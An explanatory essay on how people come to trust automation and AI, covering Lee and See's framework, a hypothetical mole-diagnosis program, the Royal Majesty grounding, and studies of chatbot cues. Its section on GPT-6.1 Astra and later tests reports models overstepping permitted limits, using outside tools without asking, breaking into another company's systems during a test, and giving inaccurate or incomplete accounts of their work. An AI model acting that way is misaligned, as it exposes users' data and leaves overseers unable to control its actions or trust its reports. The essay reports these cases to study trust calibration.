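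Expertise has no single effect on trust, because knowing the task and knowing the automation can have opposite effects. In Riley's 1996 comparison, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, while the students had more confidence in themselves. But in a study of car navigation, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way. These drivers may also have recognised bad routes more easily, in which case the larger drop in trust would partly reflect better information.

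### Colleagues, roles and culture

People often start to trust a system before they have any experience of it, because of what others say. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because they trust how engineers are educated and regulated. A doctor might similarly trust a diagnostic program because a regulator approved it or a senior colleague uses it.

Other people's experience is a better guide when the doctor can connect it with her own situation. If a colleague says that the mole program missed a cancer in a blurred photograph, she has a reason to trust the program less on blurred photographs. If she hears only that it "missed one", she may trust it less on all photographs, including the clear ones on which it does well, which would reduce her trust without making it more appropriate.

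The way a clinic arranges its work can affect reliance without affecting trust. Suppose one clinic shows the program's answer in the patient's record before the doctor has looked at the mole, and expects her to write a justification if she disagrees. Following the program is then easier than disagreeing with it. In another clinic, she has to open a separate application to get the answer, which makes the program easier to ignore. She could follow it much more often in the first clinic even if her opinion of it were the same in both.

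Professional roles also determine who answers for a mistake. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in 2000, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others knew they were handing it to an automatic controller, which ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more strongly related to delegation among those who knew the partner was automated. Participants' beliefs about how trustworthy they appeared to others influenced delegation only when they thought the partner was human. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that they keep it all when they delegate to a machine. This would give a doctor who must sign the diagnosis a reason to hesitate to rely on a program even if she trusts it.

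Most evidence on national culture concerns trust between people. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, the Americans trusted other people more in general and gave more weight to reputation, while the Japanese placed more value on exchange based on personal relationships. In a study of online shops, customers from Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted a simple design, but Finns were the most wary of a complex one and Icelanders the most trusting. Lee and See also count occupational groups as cultures. Zuboff's field studies, for example, found that operators with previous exposure to computers were more accepting of automation.

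None of this shows that one group's trust was more appropriate than another's. To show that, researchers would have to compare each group's trust with what the system could do for that group. In 2004 Lee and See wrote that very little research on automation had examined individual, organisational or cultural context.

### Workload, risk and time to check

Lee and See report that operators detected almost all automation failures when monitoring was their only task, but did worse when they had several tasks and the automation was very reliable. Researchers found the same result when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults.

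Lee and See's first explanation for why operators miss automation failures is excessive trust. A busy operator trusts the automation, checks it less, sees fewer failures and trusts it more. Their alternative is that operators divide their attention sensibly, weighing the time checking takes against the chance of a failure. An operator who rarely checks a highly reliable system will miss some failures, but she may still be making the best use of her time.

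The few studies that measured trust under different workloads, three of which Patton compares, had mixed results. Chien and colleagues found more trust under the heavier load. Zhang and Yang found no change in trust or reliance, although people spent less time looking at the automated task. Karpinsky and colleagues found that as workload rose, people looked at the automation less and also trusted it less, so growing trust cannot explain why they looked less. They may have had no attention to spare. Workload would then affect whether people act on their trust by relying on the automation, as Lee and See propose.

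Difficulty seems to matter more when automation is always present than when people must choose to turn it on. Most studies of always-present automation that Patton reviews found that people depend on it more as a task gets harder. In her warehouse experiment, though, 60 and 55 per cent of participants chose the alert in the two versions, a difference that chance could explain. This was a rather indirect test, because harder barcodes made the other task harder, not the judgement of when a truck was full. In her second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, perceived workload affected use. A task may therefore have to feel noticeably harder before people ask for help.

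In Lee and See's account, perceived risk comes in when people form an intention to rely on automation or not. A doctor may follow the mole program on a harmless-looking spot but want a laboratory test when the patient has a history of melanoma, without trusting the program less. Time pressure comes in later, when people act on their intention. The doctor may intend to check the program's answer but not have time, and an explanation does not help if she has no time to read it. For decisions that must be made too fast for people, some researchers propose giving the automation final authority, which removes the operator's choice instead of improving her trust.

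### Which factors have measured effects

McGrath and colleagues report that a 2022 review by Saßmannshausen and colleagues found more than 470 distinct proposed influences on trust in AI. McGrath and colleagues also summarise two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

In 2011 Hancock and colleagues found that trust in robots depended mainly on the robot's own characteristics, especially its performance, and that the person and the environment contributed little. In 2021 Kaplan and colleagues found that the person and the environment both significantly predicted trust in AI. Competence, expertise, culture and gender were among the strongest human factors, and the important environmental factors included the length of the team relationship and the level of risk. Features of the technology still had a large effect. The results may differ because people form trust in AI differently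 from trust in robots, as Kaplan and colleagues had expected, but the two analyses also drew on research from different periods.

McGrath and colleagues conclude that no single list of factors will suit every system. Their framework, CHAI-T, is for teams in which people and AI systems work together repeatedly towards a shared goal. In this framework, the characteristics of the person, technology and setting are inputs, which the team turns into trust and results through processes such as planning, coordinating and watching for one another's errors. The trust and results then become inputs to the team's next episode of work.

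McGrath and colleagues give the example of an AI system that monitors a radio telescope and alerts a person when it cannot identify an unusual reading. The episode ends after the person investigates and gives feedback. Whether she trusts the next alert depends partly on how this one turned out. A factor can therefore matter at one stage and not at another. For instance, they suggest that a system's ability to explain itself may be critical when the team is new and less important later. Their framework is a plan for research, and they call for experiments on whether processes from human teams work with AI.

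### More trust or better-matched trust

Most of these studies measure how much people trust a system, not how well their trust matches its accuracy. Suppose the mole program is right on 90 per cent of clear photographs and 60 per cent of blurred ones, and a doctor trusts it at 80 per cent on clear photographs and 70 per cent on blurred ones. A friendlier manner raises both levels of trust by 10 points. Her trust now matches the program's accuracy on clear photographs, but on blurred ones she overtrusts it by 20 points instead of 10. Researchers who recorded only her average trust would see a 10-point rise and count the friendlier manner as a success.

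To find out whether a factor makes trust more appropriate, researchers must vary both the factor and the system's capability, then check whether the factor makes trust follow capability more closely. Gender and human-like features predict trust in Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, but this alone does not show that they make trust more appropriate. Reliability is a stronger candidate, because trust that rises with reliability is at least changing in the right direction.

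The more direct evidence in Lee and See's review concerns what people understand about the situation. Masalonis found in 2000 that training made air traffic controllers' trust in their decision aids more appropriate when the aids' reliability depended on the situation. In another study, pilots used a display that predicted aircraft movements but was only partly reliable. Knowing this helped them calibrate their trust and divide their attention suitably between the prediction and the raw data.

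How work is organised can also help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing a tracking task and managing fuel. In one condition, the automation handed the engine monitoring back to them for 10 minutes. Afterwards, people in this condition detected substantially more of the automation's failures than people who had left the task to the automation throughout. This improvement in monitoring could have come from practice at reading the engine display as easily as from a change in trust.

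## What a system gives people to base trust on: performance, process and purpose

Pilots who knew that their traffic display was only partly reliable had information about its performance. In Lee and See's framework, people can also base trust on a system's process and purpose, and the information can describe the whole system or only part of it.

### The three bases

Performance is what a system does now and has done in the past, including how reliably it achieves the user's goals. For the mole program, this is the record of how its answers compared with laboratory results. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. A doctor learns about process when she reads that the program compares a mole's border and colours with those in its training photographs. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended.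 If they built the program for moles on adults, a doctor who tries it on a child's rash is using it outside its purpose, even if its record is good.

Lee and Moray introduced these names in 1992, but research on trust between people already had similar lists. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied personal relationships, wrote of predictability, dependability and faith. Zuboff's operators based their trust first on trial and error, then on an understanding of the technology, and finally on a leap of faith. Lee and See sort the terms from 14 such accounts under the three bases. Their sorting isn't always consistent. They define performance as including predictability, but put one earlier author's "predictability" under process.

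They also match the bases to the three grounds for trust in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account. The closest match is between performance and ability. Process corresponds to integrity, or keeping to acceptable principles, because both concern what underlies individual actions and makes them consistent. A program may have no principles, but a doctor who knows its method can decide whether she accepts it and expect the program to use it again.

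Purpose corresponds to benevolence, but this match is the loosest because designers can intend something the user would not want. If a doctor uses the program that favours removals, and uses it as its maker intended, she is within its purpose even though the maker does not mean well by her patients. Judging purpose therefore involves asking both whether the designers built the system for this job and whether they wanted what the user wants.

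There is some evidence that people distinguish between the three bases. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant rated their trust on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in how well the plant ran explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, but a fault had its largest effect on the process ratings.

### Which part of the system

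Information about performance, process or purpose can describe the whole system, one of its functions or a single mode. The table applies this to the mole program and adds an imaginary screening mode.

| Part | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Share of all its outputs that are right | Software that analyses photographs | To help doctors assess moles |
| Measuring function | Almost no error in width | Compares the mole with a scale in the photograph | To record growth between visits |
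| Diagnosis function | 90% right on clear photographs, 60% on blurred ones | Matches patterns learned from past cases | To advise on removal |
| Screening mode | Misses fewer cancers, gives more false alarms | Raises an alert on weaker evidence | To select patients for a closer look |

A doctor who sees only the information in the top row might take a screening-mode alert as advice to remove the mole, although the designers meant it as a reason to look again. Lee and See suggest that trust with high functional specificity may require separate information at every level.

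Operators can trust some parts of a system more than others. In two sets of experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. How finely people distinguish the parts depends on what the system shows them and what they are trying to do.

Trust at one level is also a poor guide to trust at another. Lee and See cite research on trust between people that found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific person. People's reasons for trust can differ between levels. Employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether it seemed supportive and just. For example, a doctor may trust her hospital because it treats its staff fairly, but that is not evidence that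 the software it buys is reliable.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, apply the three bases to AI models, calling them ability, process integrity and intention benevolence. They distinguish trust in the model from trust in the company behind it and trust in AI as a technology, but warn that users cannot always do so. For example, a familiar brand name could raise a user's trust in a new model she knows nothing about.

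### Inferring one basis from another

People rarely have direct evidence for all three bases, so they infer the rest. Lee and See describe inferences from performance through process to purpose, and in the reverse direction. They argue that designs that make sound inferences easier should make trust more appropriate. However, each inference can fail, and with trained AI systems it can fail in new ways.

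A long run of right answers is evidence of a sound method, but not proof. The mole program could be right often just by detecting rulers, if doctors in the hospital that supplied the photographs laid a ruler only beside moles that worried them. Its answers would be good as long as doctors kept this habit. In a clinic where nobody used rulers, or where everyone did, its past record would be a poor guide to its accuracy.

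People can also use what they know about a system's method to predict its performance. On the Royal Majesty, an officer who realised that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning could have predicted, before seeing any error, that its error would grow with wind and current. People cannot make such predictions if the description of the method is too general. A doctor who is told that a program was "trained on 100,000 photographs" cannot work out from this how it will do on a blurred photograph or on a rare kind of mole.

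How a system works can also suggest what its designers wanted, but it isn't enough to establish their motive. If the program recommends removal on slight evidence, a doctor might conclude that the maker cared most about not missing a cancer. A maker whose customers earn a fee for each removal would have reason to choose the same setting.

A doctor who knows that a program was built to recognise melanoma (its purpose) may assume that it examines the mole (its process). This is a fair assumption about conventional software, whose designers write the steps themselves. Developers of a trained system specify the task and supply examples, and the system learns whatever patterns produce the right answers, which may include the presence of a ruler in the photo.

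People also infer how well a system will perform directly from its purpose. In research that Lee and See cite, people thought a television set that showed only news had better content than one that showed a variety of programmes. Specialisation can be an advantage, but a label describes what the designers intended, which they may not have achieved.

Lee and See expect trust to suffer when an inference conflicts with what a person observes or with another inference. They cite a study of managers in which it was particularly damaging when a manager's actions didn't match the intentions the manager had conveyed. This loss of trust can be appropriate. If the mole program attributes its answer to an irregular border but the highlighted area covers a ruler, the doctor has good reason to trust it less. Agreement between the bases is weaker evidence, because a maker can give a consistent account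 of a poor product.

### One basis or several

Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several. Suppose the mole program gives two doctors three wrong answers in a week, all on blurred photographs. One doctor knows only the program's record, so the errors weaken her only basis for trusting it, and she may stop using it altogether. The other also knows that the program depends on fine detail, which blur destroys. She can explain the errors and trust the program less on blurred photographs, while trusting it as much as before on clear ones.

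Lee and See add that trust based on an understanding of someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. They draw this from Rempel and colleagues' work on personal relationships, so the finding may not fully apply to machines. Still, it could explain why a doctor who believes that a system's maker wants to fix its mistakes might tolerate a week of poor performance.

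Steady trust can still be wrong, since the same doctor might keep excusing errors long after the program became worse than her own judgement. Having several bases for trust also helps less if they come from one source. If the accuracy figures, the account of the method and the statement of aims all come from the maker's brochure, they can all be wrong together, as the receiver and the hourly plot were on the Royal Majesty.

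### ChatGPT as an example

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, shows how hard it can be for users to get information about a system's performance, process and purpose. Users of ChatGPT's work version can choose among several language models, some of which have settings for how much computation, or "reasoning effort", the model uses for an answer. The name ChatGPT therefore covers many combinations of model and settings.

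A single model's performance can vary even on the same question. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, on questions that require finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5 per cent of them correctly on all five attempts and got the other 37.5 per cent wrong at least once. Users normally ask once, and two questions about the same spreadsheet can look equally easy to them even if the model answers only one reliably.

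A model's performance also depends on its effort setting. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Terra, a cheaper model, on prompts chosen to provoke errors. Terra was wrong on 16.7 per cent at low effort and 4.3 per cent at maximum effort. These rates don't reflect everyday use, but they show that a user who trusts Terra equally at every effort setting would misjudge at least one of them. Success at one kind of work also doesn't guarantee success at another. OpenAI says that Terra equals the more expensive GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, but recommends other models for the most complex coding.

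Process is even harder to learn about. OpenAI's engineers choose the training data and methods and can inspect every number in a finished model, but those numbers do not form rules that a person could read. The company can therefore find that a model's behaviour has changed before it knows why. For example, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI found the model worse than its predecessor in some respects and still had to investigate the cause.

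The purpose of a system built on a trained model includes both what the developer wants and what the model tends to do. The developer wants useful work for customers and income for the company, among other things, but the model's tendencies can differ from what the developer wanted. A conventional controller can also behave in ways its designers didn't expect, but they can usually trace the unexpected behavior to a rule they wrote.

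### A more capable model that exceeded its limits

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably keep within what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", the limits of what the user has permitted. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also showed more of what OpenAI classes as deception, such as inaccurate reports of what it had and had not done.

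According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the same model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at carrying out difficult tasks from start to finish, and less likely to give up on them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI wanted both, but this model was more persistent and worse at staying within limits. It is less clear whether the added persistence caused the regression, which the company had yet to explain.

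A user who judged GPT-6.1 Astra by the tasks it completed would have had reason to trust it more than its predecessor. Suppose she asks the model to correct a budget, and it cannot open one of the files. If it sends the file to an outside conversion service without asking, she may receive an excellent budget and never learn that confidential figures have left the company. The budget would be accurate evidence of the model's performance on that task, but she would be wrong to infer from it that the model does only what she allows.

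When an assistant works alone for an hour, the user often learns what it did from its own summary. If the summary omits a failed step, her record of the assistant's performance will be wrong. More experience with the assistant will not correct her trust unless she checks the work in some other way.

Earlier tests show how hard such tendencies are to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the public product's safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software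 it depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that these attacks took place only in simulation. Both results can be right because they come from different tasks, so a score of zero on one test of restraint is not evidence of restraint in general.

The next version did not fully solve the problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after withholding GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's own assessment that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows human intentions, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

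### Integrity and benevolence in the model or its makers

Lee and See give some support both to the view that GPT-6.1 Astra can lack integrity and to the view that only OpenAI can. They hold that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They also observe that people attribute motives to machines as the machines become more sophisticated. In 2004, the designers' intentions could account for most of what purpose, as a basis for trust, had to explain.

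Developers' aims now explain less of a model's behavior. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI stopped wanting its models to respect the limits of users' permission between August and September. The model changed, so a user who looked only at the company's aims would have missed the change. This is the best reason for Liao and Sundar's decision to keep process integrity and intention benevolence as attributes of the model. "Integrity" can then mean a tendency to keep within agreed limits and report honestly, which researchers can test without deciding whether a model has motives. Such tendencies also fit awkwardly into the original scheme, because exceeding a user's permission is both a failure of integrity, which belongs under process, and a departure from the designers' intent, which belongs under purpose.

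The case against such words rests on what people infer from them. People who call a colleague honest expect him to be honest in situations they have never seen him in, because they take honesty to be part of his character. GPT-6 Astra's results in the two tests do not support a similar expectation about a model. Lee and See point out that trust between people also depends on mutual awareness, which they do not see between people and machines. A person may behave well because he knows that someone trusts him and wants a favourable response.

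Integrity therefore applies to machines only in a reduced form, as a claim about how a particular version behaves in the kinds of situation tested. Benevolence applies less well. A test can show that a model stayed within its limits, but it is unclear what result would show that it did so out of concern for the user. Questions about whose interests a system serves are better put to its makers, who decide what to train for, what to sell and, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, what to withhold.

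Users are badly placed to ask those questions themselves, but auditors and certifiers can ask on their behalf. Liao and Sundar describe Ben Shneiderman's three-layer proposal: reliable systems, a safety culture in the organisations that build them, and certification by independent overseers. They also cite Knowles and Richards, who trace public distrust of AI to weak regulation. On that view, documents that outsiders can audit give the public signs of trustworthiness, establish what counts as a breach, and allow someone to exercise control.

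Trust in a certified system is partly trust in the institution that certifies it. Lee and See report research that distinguishes this institutional trust, which is based on contracts, legal procedures and formal rules, from trust based on shared values. Rules can raise people's expectations of good performance in normal operation, but they can have a negative effect in abnormal circumstances. They are also a poor remedy after someone has violated basic values, when relying on them can reduce trust further. In one experiment, trust fell substantially when the researchers removed the binding contracts that had defined people's roles. A certificate of accuracy would probably not reassure a patient who learned that the maker of a mole program had designed it to increase removals.

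A certificate can also go out of date. Approval of GPT-6 Astra would not have shown how GPT-6.1 would behave, because one update changed its behaviour. OpenAI's own tests detected that change, but the company was judging a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Independent testers have less to lose from a bad result, and the UK institute's finding shows that they can uncover behaviour that a developer's headline test misses. A hospital that relies on a certificate when buying the mole program should find out who carried out the tests, which version they examined, and whether the test photographs were as blurred as its own.

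## How people turn information into trust

A doctor can have the mole program's certificate, its test results and a year of its answers and still trust it too much or too little. Much depends on how she processes this information. Lee and See describe three processes, analytic, analogical and affective.

### Reasoning, categories and feelings

In the analytic process, a person works out what the evidence implies. The doctor looks at how sharp the photograph is and compares the program's record on such photographs with her own. Under ideal conditions, her trust would then match the program's ability. But this takes time, attention and data, and Lee and See doubt that people do it often. They note that even experts seldom compare all their options by conscious calculation.

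The analogical process takes less effort. A person judges the system by a category she already has a view of, or by a rule or a reputation. The doctor might trust the program because it is a certified medical device and other certified devices have served her well. In 1995 Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that people responded more slowly to warnings when there were false alarms, but that gossip suggesting false alarms were rarer than they really were could counteract this.

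In the affective process, a person responds emotionally when a system confirms or violates her expectations, even ones she has never put into words. One of Zuboff's operators used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable working away from the boiler after computers were introduced.

Feelings can also come before reasoning. In a gambling experiment by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, healthy people's skin response, a sign of emotion, changed before they made risky choices. They began to avoid these choices before they consciously recognised the risk. Patients with damage to part of the frontal brain could still reason, but they showed no such response to large losses and gambled much worse. Lee and See infer that emotion may be critical in decisions to rely on automation, though the experiment did not involve automation.

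People can base their trust on analysis, categories or feelings. Which of these dominates depends on how long they have known the system, what information they have and how the display presents it. Analysis takes spare attention and a workable understanding of the system. Judging by category, such as relying on the formal rules behind a certificate, works best in normal operation. Feelings can guide people when no rule fits and they have no capacity left for analysis.

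The processes also affect one another. Analysis and analogy both contribute to the feeling of trust, but feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. Existing trust affects which information a person looks for and how she interprets it. A doctor who likes the program may blame its errors on bad photographs, while one it once embarrassed may remember only the errors.

A display can therefore change trust even if the system stays the same. Yeh and Wickens found that people trusted and relied on a target-finding aid more when its images were more realistic. Montgomery and Sorkin varied the brightness of several information sources to show how reliable each one was, and people gave more weight to the reliable sources. Neither realism nor brightness is in itself a good reason for trust, but brightness was useful in this experiment because it matched the sources' reliability.

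### MATCH: from features to rules of thumb

Liao and Sundar combined Lee and See's ideas with research on how people judge websites. Their model, MATCH, is named for the underlying AI model, the system's affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics. Affordances are the features through which users learn about a system or act on it. Liao and Sundar list the content the system generates, the information it gives about itself and the ways people can interact with it. Each offers cues that can affect trust, whether or not they reflect the AI model's real qualities.

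People process cues in two ways. In systematic processing, they examine the information carefully, as in Lee and See's analytic process. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" or "machines are more reliable than people". They are more likely to use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to examine the information.

A rule of thumb can be sound for one user and unsound for another. Liao and Sundar imagine an app called HealthChecker that suggests diagnoses from symptoms. Its users include Eric, who has no expertise in medicine or AI, and Jessie, a doctor. Suppose the app gives each of them the diagnosis they already had in mind, and both take this as a sign that it is accurate. This is reasonable for Jessie because her own diagnoses are usually right, but Eric's guess is a poor test of the app.

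In MATCH, errors can arise when the system presents cues and when people process them. A cue may be false, or it may be unrelated to the AI model, like an attractive screen. People may also apply a bad rule to a true and relevant cue, such as taking the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if its maker uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust.

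Truthfulness is hard to ensure because makers can profit from deceiving people. Liao and Sundar borrow a remedy from signalling theory, which explains how animals and people show their qualities to others. A signal stays reliable if sending it takes more resources than those who lack the quality can spare. They therefore want the industry to favour expensive cues, such as comprehensive documentation, a good audit record and certification by an established board, which cost far more than an accuracy figure on the screen. They acknowledge that expensive cues could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

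To be hard to fake, a cue must be more expensive to produce for a bad system than for a good one. An independent test of the mole program on blurred photographs meets this condition, because money spent on presentation would not help a poor program pass. Liao and Sundar count any investment of time, development or infrastructure as expense, but expense alone is not enough, because a rich company could afford a beautiful display for a poor program.

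### The trustworthiness assessment model

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) breaks the process into finer steps. Its trustworthiness assessment model adapts psychological theories about how people judge one another, for instance how they infer that someone is extraverted from their talkativeness and colourful clothes. People cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness, just as they cannot observe extraversion, so they infer it from cues. The result is the system's perceived trustworthiness.

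Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to a person's own standards. Suppose a light-skinned person and a dark-skinned person both want a system that classifies melanomas with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A system that is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin meets that standard for the first person but not for the second.

Perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness only if the cues are relevant, available, detected and used. The first two conditions depend on the system, and the last two depend on the person. The grounding of the Royal Majesty involved failures of all four.

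| Condition | What it requires | Failure on the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue reflects how trustworthy the system is | The hourly plot agreed with the receiver, as it would have done wherever the ship was |
| Availability | The person has access to the cue | The position alarm compared two estimates based on the same inputs, so it never sounded |
| Detection | The person notices the cue | The watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters "DR" and "SOL" |
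| Use | The person interprets and weighs the cue correctly | The second officer heard reports of blue and white water dead ahead and did nothing |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Larger letters might have helped the officers notice that the receiver had lost its signal, but they would not have made the hourly plot an independent check.

People can also notice a relevant cue and give it the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced laypeople more than information from large-scale testing. Small samples are often misleading. If the mole program is right on 90 per cent of clear photographs, about one doctor in 14 would see it make three or more errors on her first ten. A doctor who then trusted it much less would be giving her own experience too much weight.

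Some cues come from other people's judgements. A developer tests a system and publishes figures, a certifier uses these figures to award a label, and a manager uses the label when deciding what to buy. Schlicker and colleagues call the figures and the label secondary cues, because they result from someone else's assessment and reflect that person's standards. If a clinic's manager praises the mole program because it saves money, a doctor may take the praise as evidence of accuracy. Her trust would be wrong even though the manager judged the program correctly by their own standards.

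### Trust from a mental model

The models so far trace the path from cues to trust but do not predict how much a given cue will change it. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, offer a formula. They assume that a person has several possible mental models of a system, each a picture of what it can do and what it aims at, and considers some more likely than others. Her trust rises with her overall estimate of the chance that the system will keep a contract:

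P(contract kept) = sum over all models of P(contract kept if the model is true) × P(the model is true)

Suppose a robot has to lift a heavy block, and a person thinks it equally likely that the robot is strong or weak. She expects a strong robot to succeed 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent, so she estimates its chance of success at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 per cent. If she then sees the robot lift the block, Bayes' rule raises her probability that it is strong to 90 per cent and her estimate of its chance of success to 82 per cent. Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when this estimate equals the system's real chance of keeping the contract, which here means lifting the block. If the robot is strong, its real chance is 90 per cent, so she still undertrusts it by 8 points.

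The formula also separates trust from reliance. The person accepts the robot's help if accepting has a higher expected value than refusing. If success earns 10 points, failure loses 20 and refusing loses 2, she should accept only when she estimates the chance of success at above 60 per cent. She would refuse before seeing the robot lift the block and accept afterwards.

Zahedi and colleagues tested whether trust changes as the framework predicts. They asked 123 people to imagine advising their company on buying a robot, and measured their trust with a 15-item questionnaire before and after they watched a video. The videos covered three tasks, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, so there were six groups of 18 to 22 people. In the first task, the robot either lifted a heavy block or failed to. In the second, it either put the purple block that was easiest to reach in a bowl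 or moved two red blocks to reach a different purple one. In the third, it helped either the participant's friend or the friend's rival in a stacking contest.

The favourable videos raised trust in all three tasks. Among the unfavourable ones, only the failed lift clearly lowered it. Trust fell slightly when the robot helped the rival, but the drop could have been due to chance. When the robot took the roundabout route to the purple block, trust rose, contrary to the prediction.

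Zahedi and colleagues explain the rise by noting that participants had also learned that the robot could do the job. The formula fits this result if the contract was only to put a purple block in the bowl. If the contract was to do so in the easiest way, as participants had been told to expect, trust should have fallen. Researchers can therefore use the formula to make a firm prediction only when they know which contract people have in mind.

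The weak result for the rival may come from the questionnaire, which measured purpose by participants' faith that the robot would complete its task, not by whose side they thought it was on. The experiment also tested only whether trust rose or fell. It did not compare trust with a robot's real chance of success, so it did not test the formula for appropriate trust.

### Fluent, confident and human-like chatbots

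People usually need some knowledge to answer a technical question fluently and in detail, so fluency is a fair sign of a person's competence. It is a less reliable sign in language models, because their wrong answers can read just like right ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists fluent explanations among the reasons people may rely too much on these models.

A model's stated confidence is another poor cue. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their right and wrong answers. Across six combinations of model and question set, confidence was high for both, so it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

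A language model's stated confidence can depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the figures should total 100 per cent. They totalled roughly 135 to 243 per cent when the answer came from the user, and 198 to 315 per cent when it came from the model. A user who treats such confidence as evidence of accuracy is using a cue of low relevance, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people do rely on it too much.

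A human-like manner can also raise trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people complete more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of what the other person thinks and feels) all predicted trust. The effects were stronger for personal topics, such as relationship advice. The study did not measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

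People seem to judge human-likeness and ability separately. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, competence did not predict how human-like a chatbot seemed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with about 2,400 people. Users rated the most human-like version of a chatbot 0.39 points more "humanlike" than the least human-like version, but not significantly more intelligent or competent. The effect on human-likeness was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan, and the effects on trust also varied around the world. If a warm manner raises trust without changing what people think a chatbot can do, it probably works through feeling rather than analysis.

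Trust gained this way may not last. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites studies in which first-person pronouns and emotional language made language models' output seem more credible and less risky. It also cites evidence that human-like design inflates expectations, so a single failure can make people angrier.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) measured discrimination more directly, by asking people to rate the accuracy of right and wrong chatbot answers. Right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If you picked a right and a wrong answer at random, the right one would have the higher rating only about 55 per cent of the time. The subject of the answer mattered almost as much as whether it was right, with medical answers averaging 3.60 and mathematical ones 3.75. People may have been judging partly by subject, though the medical answers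 could also have differed in other ways.

When the researchers revealed which answers were right, participants' trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by an average of 1.42 after wrong ones. When their trust failed to track accuracy, this was therefore more because errors were hard to recognise than because they did not care about them.

Even explicit corrections do not always work. In the crowdsourced study *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated a false statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate) before and after reading a chatbot's response to it. They also listed three search terms they would take from the response, to imitate an information search. Most forms of pushback, in which the chatbot challenged the statement, did not reliably convey that it was false. The researchers think the way chatbots structure their responses may obscure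 the challenge, which would be a failure of detection. But some readers may have noticed the challenge without realising how serious it was, which would be a failure of use.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it independently. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both automation bias and complacency, a related tendency to rely on automation, to how people divide their attention. According to research by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Lee and See, a highly reliable system can also make other cues seem redundant. Schlicker and colleagues treat automation bias as a failure to use cues correctly. It can also keep people from detecting cues. For example, a doctor who accepts the program's answer at once may never look for the feature that would contradict it.

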